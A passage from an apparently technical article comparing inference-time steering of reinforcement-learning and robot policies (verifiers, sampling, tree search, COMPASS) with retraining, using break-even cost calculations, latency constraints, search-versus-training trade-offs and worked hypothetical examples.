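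ASK's uncertainty threshold would also need retuning if the language model were replaced. Monteiro and colleagues ran 22 separate searches to tune it, and the best values were above 0.9 for language models with 3 to 14 billion weights but below 0.55 for those with 1.5 or 72 billion.

A developer with a fixed dataset can also choose which network to train on it. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared using the same robot data to train a verifier with using it to train the policy further. The verifier gave results 22% better on familiar simulated tasks and 13% better on unfamiliar ones, with much less training computation. That comparison leaves out the computation needed at inference time, when a robot using the verifier has to generate and score several actions for each of several rewordings of its instruction.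 A language model writes the rewordings before the robot starts moving, so writing them doesn't delay each step.

Retraining can also increase the computation needed at inference time. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that policies that compute more per decision can generalise better to longer tasks, but a retrained policy of this kind uses that extra computation at every step.

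### The break-even point

Let $R$ be the cost of retraining, $S$ the cost of setting up the added component, and $e$ the extra cost of each decision with that component. The two approaches cost the same after $n$ decisions, where $R = S + ne$, so

$$n = \frac{R - S}{e}$$

Take an invented example in which retraining costs \$20,000, a verifier costs \$2,000 to set up, and each steered decision costs an extra \$0.0001. The break-even point is

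$$\frac{20{,}000 - 2{,}000}{0.0001} = 180 \text{ million decisions}$$

A robot that makes 15 decisions a second without stopping reaches this in about 139 days. Steering is cheaper before then and retraining is cheaper afterwards. Small changes to the example move the date a long way:

| Version of the example | Break-even point | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| one robot | 180 million decisions | 139 days |
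| 100 robots | 180 million decisions in total | 33 hours |
| one robot that runs the verifier once every 8 movements | 180 million decisions | 3 years |
| one robot whose extra cost is \$0.0005 per decision | 36 million decisions | 28 days |
| one robot whose steered policy has one more \$50 failure per million decisions | 120 million decisions | 93 days |

The third row resembles the real robots of Zhang and Shah, which carried out eight movements from each chosen proposal before sampling again. The fourth could arise with a system like ASK. Suppose a query costs \$0.0005 and the policy triggers one at 20% of steps, for an average of \$0.0001. If new conditions make the policy uncertain everywhere, as they did on the smaller FrozenLake maps, it triggers a query at every step and the cost rises fivefold. A developer should therefore measure the intervention rate in the conditions where the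 policy fails, because the rate in familiar conditions may be far too low. (ASK's 100 passes through the policy network add a cost at every step, even when it makes no query.)

The formula also assumes that the policy needs retraining only once. If the robot's task changed after 90 days, the \$20,000 retrained policy would be out of date, while steering would have cost \$13,664 by then.

### When time is the limit

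At 15 decisions a second, the robot has 67 milliseconds for each one. RoboMonkey runs at about 1.5 decisions a second on one high-end GPU, ten times too slow. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) measured 1,195 milliseconds for a simplified version of RoboMonkey with only four candidates on an older GPU. Zhang and Shah's system kept up with 15 movements a second because its verifier is very fast and the GPU can generate the proposals together.

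Skipping computation on easy decisions saves much time only if that computation takes up a large share of the total. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains policies that refine each decision up to eight times but can stop early. Stopping early cut the time per decision by 31–44% on control and robotics tasks. In another test, all eight refinements together took only 16% of the total time, so skipping them would have saved little.

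### What a search budget can buy

Some problems allow minutes or hours for an answer. Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies*, studied what a trained policy can achieve if it may attempt the same problem many times in simulation and submit only its best solution. They compared four strategies:

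- *Stochastic sampling* runs the policy repeatedly with random choices and keeps the best attempt.
- *Tree search* extends several partial solutions, lets the policy finish each one in simulation, and continues from those with the highest scores.
- *Online fine-tuning* updates the policy's weights after each batch of attempts at the problem.
- *COMPASS* searches a collection of specialised policies. Before deployment, the developer gives the policy an extra input of 16 numbers and trains it again. For each training problem, only the best-performing settings of those numbers count towards the update, so different settings come to suit different problems. On a new problem, the program tries many settings and draws the next batch from around the best half.

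All 17 test tasks involved teams of agents. In 13 of them, robots fetched shelves in a warehouse. Two were StarCraft battles, and two required agents to route the wires of a circuit board without crossing them. Chalumeau and colleagues first trained three kinds of policy until they stopped improving. The best kind, Sable, still scored below 70% of the maximum with a single attempt on 14 of the tasks.

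With a limit of 30 seconds per problem and 64 simultaneous attempts, the best results were, in relative terms, 45% higher on average than the best single-attempt results, and 126% higher on one task. Sable with COMPASS won close to 100% of the time on every task that had a win rate. COMPASS was the best strategy overall, and sampling beat online fine-tuning at this budget.

A second experiment allowed up to 300 seconds and between 4 and 256 simultaneous attempts, for a total of 60,928 evaluations on the same type of GPU:

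| Strategy | What it needs | How it responds to a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| stochastic sampling | repeated attempts and a score | improves least, because later attempts learn nothing from earlier ones |
| tree search | a simulator that can restart from a partial solution | sometimes best with under 100 seconds and fewer than 10 simultaneous attempts; failed on circuit routing |
| online fine-tuning | repeated attempts, a score and access to the weights | clearly beats sampling only from 64 simultaneous attempts |
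| COMPASS | repeated attempts, a score and an earlier training run | keeps improving until it approaches the maximum |

*Breaking the performance ceiling in Reinforcement Learning*, InstaDeep's summary of its own study, recommends tree search when computation is abundant and time is short. The detailed results support the condition about time better than the one about computation, since tree search took the lead on two warehouse tasks when few attempts could run at once.

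Online fine-tuning is at a disadvantage because updating the weights leaves less time for attempts. On a large warehouse task, where it struggled to match sampling, it completed 11,136 attempts in 300 seconds, compared with 17,984 for sampling. The gap was proportionally smaller on the smaller circuit task, where fine-tuning completed 115,392 attempts to sampling's 138,624 and slightly beat COMPASS.

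COMPASS adds at most 2% to the size of the policy, but each version needed another 100 million training steps, compared with 100 to 600 million for the original Sable policies. This extra training makes COMPASS partly an intrinsic method, and someone who can't retrain the policy can't use it. Online fine-tuning changes the weights during use, so only sampling and tree search are purely extrinsic.

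A 30-second search may also sound smaller than it was. With Sable and 64 simultaneous attempts, sampling completed between 1,536 and 13,760 full episodes in that time. These strategies therefore need either an accurate simulator or real attempts that are cheap and harmless. They suit circuit routing, container loading and train timetabling, which Chalumeau and colleagues give as real applications. If the real task involves chance, a sequence of actions that did well in one simulated run may do worse in practice.

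A smaller test suggests that the benefit isn't limited to teams. In Craftax, a difficult survival game for one agent, 30 seconds of sampling raised the score from 18.8% to 25.8% of the maximum. But Chalumeau and colleagues leave the comparison of strategies under distribution shift to future work. Their results show that search helps with hard problems of a familiar kind, but they are weaker evidence that it would help a policy that fails because conditions have changed.

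For planning problems, the break-even point is often too high to reach in practice. At a hypothetical price of \$2 per GPU-hour, 30 seconds of search costs about 1.7 cents. With the same \$18,000 difference in initial costs as before, search stays cheaper for the first 1.08 million problems. A company that routes ten circuit boards a day would need almost 300 years to route that many.

### Exchanging training for search

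Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a better-trained policy saves in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, an algorithm that uses a network to guide its search of future moves and trains the network on the resulting games. He then varied how much search each network could use when playing.

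At the same playing strength on a 9×9 board, ten times as much training computation replaced about fifteen times as much search, down to the point where almost no search was left. If this held exactly, the search required would follow

$$C_{\text{search}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}$$

and doubling the training would reduce it by a factor of about 2.3.

Jones had expected search to cost much less than training, since search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. His result is consistent with that, because it compares ratios rather than amounts. If training costs \$1,000 and search costs 1.5 cents per move, ten times the training costs an extra \$9,000 and reduces search to 0.1 cents per move, which pays off after about 640,000 moves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues similarly that, for language models, extra training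 costs little per query if the model will answer billions of queries, while heavy computation on each query makes sense for a few valuable ones.

Later work supports parts of this picture. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits the same type of curve to single-agent tasks, where each tenfold increase in training computation adds a constant number of Elo points. (Elo is a rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.) These results concern training and don't show how much search it replaces, so they don't establish a general exchange rate between the two.

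*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) provides a baseline for the gains from search. If two players draw random candidates and the best candidate wins, a player with ten times as many draws has odds of 10 to 1, so independent sampling gains exactly 400 Elo per tenfold increase in draws. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a small network rated 1,658 without search reached 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Counting play without search as one search, it gained about 320 points per tenfold increase, somewhat less than the 400-point baseline. The comparison is rough because the chess ratings come from games against a fixed set of opponents.

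All these games have perfect simulators. The case for training is stronger when a learned model scores the candidates. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model and finds that generating more candidates helps more than adding training data when the scoring is good and the task is easy enough. Chalumeau and colleagues found larger gains on harder tasks, but they had exact scores, and their policies had already stopped improving with training.

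### Training the gains back into the policy

A developer can pay for search during training and avoid some of the cost at deployment. The steered system attempts the task, and the policy then learns to produce the actions that the search or verifier selected. If $a^*$ is the selected action in a successful attempt, the new weights minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid o)\right]$$

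which makes those actions more likely without any search. This is a form of *distillation*. AlphaZero repeats a similar cycle throughout training, with each improved network making the next search stronger.

In Zhang and Shah's simulated tasks, fine-tuning on successful steered attempts kept about three quarters of the gain from steering (9.7 of 12.6 percentage points) with no steering afterwards. On real robots, fine-tuning on 20 to 100 of these attempts gave similar results to fine-tuning on the same number of human demonstrations. However, they tested each version in only 20 trials, so the difference between 60% and 65% is a single trial.

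Collecting the data takes time as well as computation. If the steered robot succeeds half the time, 100 successes take about 200 attempts, but at a 10% success rate they take about 1,000. Someone may have to reset the scene and check the result after each attempt. The developer then pays to fine-tune the new policy and validate it, including on its old tasks. If data collection, fine-tuning and validation cost \$5,000 in total in the earlier example and made steering unnecessary, the developer would recover that cost after 50 million decisions, or about 39 days for one robot.

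Searching during training doesn't always save computation either. *TSR* (2026) adds search to the attempts that language-model agents make during training. On the Sokoban puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model took 2.05 hours to converge, compared with 1.99 hours for the baseline, but training on the WebShop shopping task required more computation than the baseline. The paper calls the method a trade-off between performance and training computation.

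Search also remains useful after distillation. The chess network had learned from games played with search, but searching during play still gained it almost 1,600 points. Search can look for new solutions in unfamiliar situations, where a distilled policy relies on what worked in training.

### A decision procedure

The following order puts the questions that can rule out whole approaches before the cost calculation:

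1. **Find the cause of the failure.** Steering is worth costing only if the policy sometimes produces the right behaviour. Other failures usually need retraining, an extra input or a planner.
2. **Check access to the weights.** Without it, the developer can still sample, plan, ask for advice or add a shield. Guidance is possible only if the developer can intervene while the policy is generating an action.
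3. **Check the simulator.** One that reproduces the failing conditions makes both retraining and search practical. Without one, the developer needs demonstrations, safe practice in the real environment or a verifier that works from observations.
4. **Measure the time per decision.** The slowest decisions matter more than the average, because a robot may be unable to wait for a late answer.
5. **Decide what guarantee is necessary.** If the system must never break a certain rule, it needs a shield with a valid model, whichever remedy the developer chooses. The shield's cost then appears on both sides and cancels out of the break-even formula.
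6. **Estimate the volume.** Calculate the break-even point from costs measured in the failing conditions, and compare it with the number of decisions expected before conditions change again.

A hypothetical electronics company uses another firm's circuit-routing policy over the internet. Its new boards are denser than those in training, and only 3% of the policy's solutions for them are valid. The company cannot access the weights, but it has a program that checks every design rule, and it can wait an hour for each of its ten boards a day. Sampling repeatedly from the policy is the obvious choice. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, 200 attempts have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one valid solution. The checker rejects invalid boards before they are made, so the company needs no guarantee about the policy itself. If some boards still fail after thousands of attempts, their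 success rate is probably close to zero, and the company should use a conventional router for them or ask the supplier to retrain the policy.

A warehouse with 100 robot arms might need to handle a new kind of slippery packaging. The policy grasps it in 40% of attempts, so it has the basic skill. The company owns the weights but has no good simulator of soft packaging, and people work near the arms. With the costs from the earlier example, steering every arm would cost about \$13,000 a day and pass the break-even point in 33 hours. Steering only five arms for two weeks would cost about \$9,100, plus \$2,000 for set-up, and would produce successful grasps for fine-tuning. The company could then test the fine-tuned policy on packages kept out of training, and on the old packaging in case the policy has forgotten how to handle it. If it passes, the company could install it on all 100 arms without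 the verifier. A shield that limits each arm's speed near people should run throughout.
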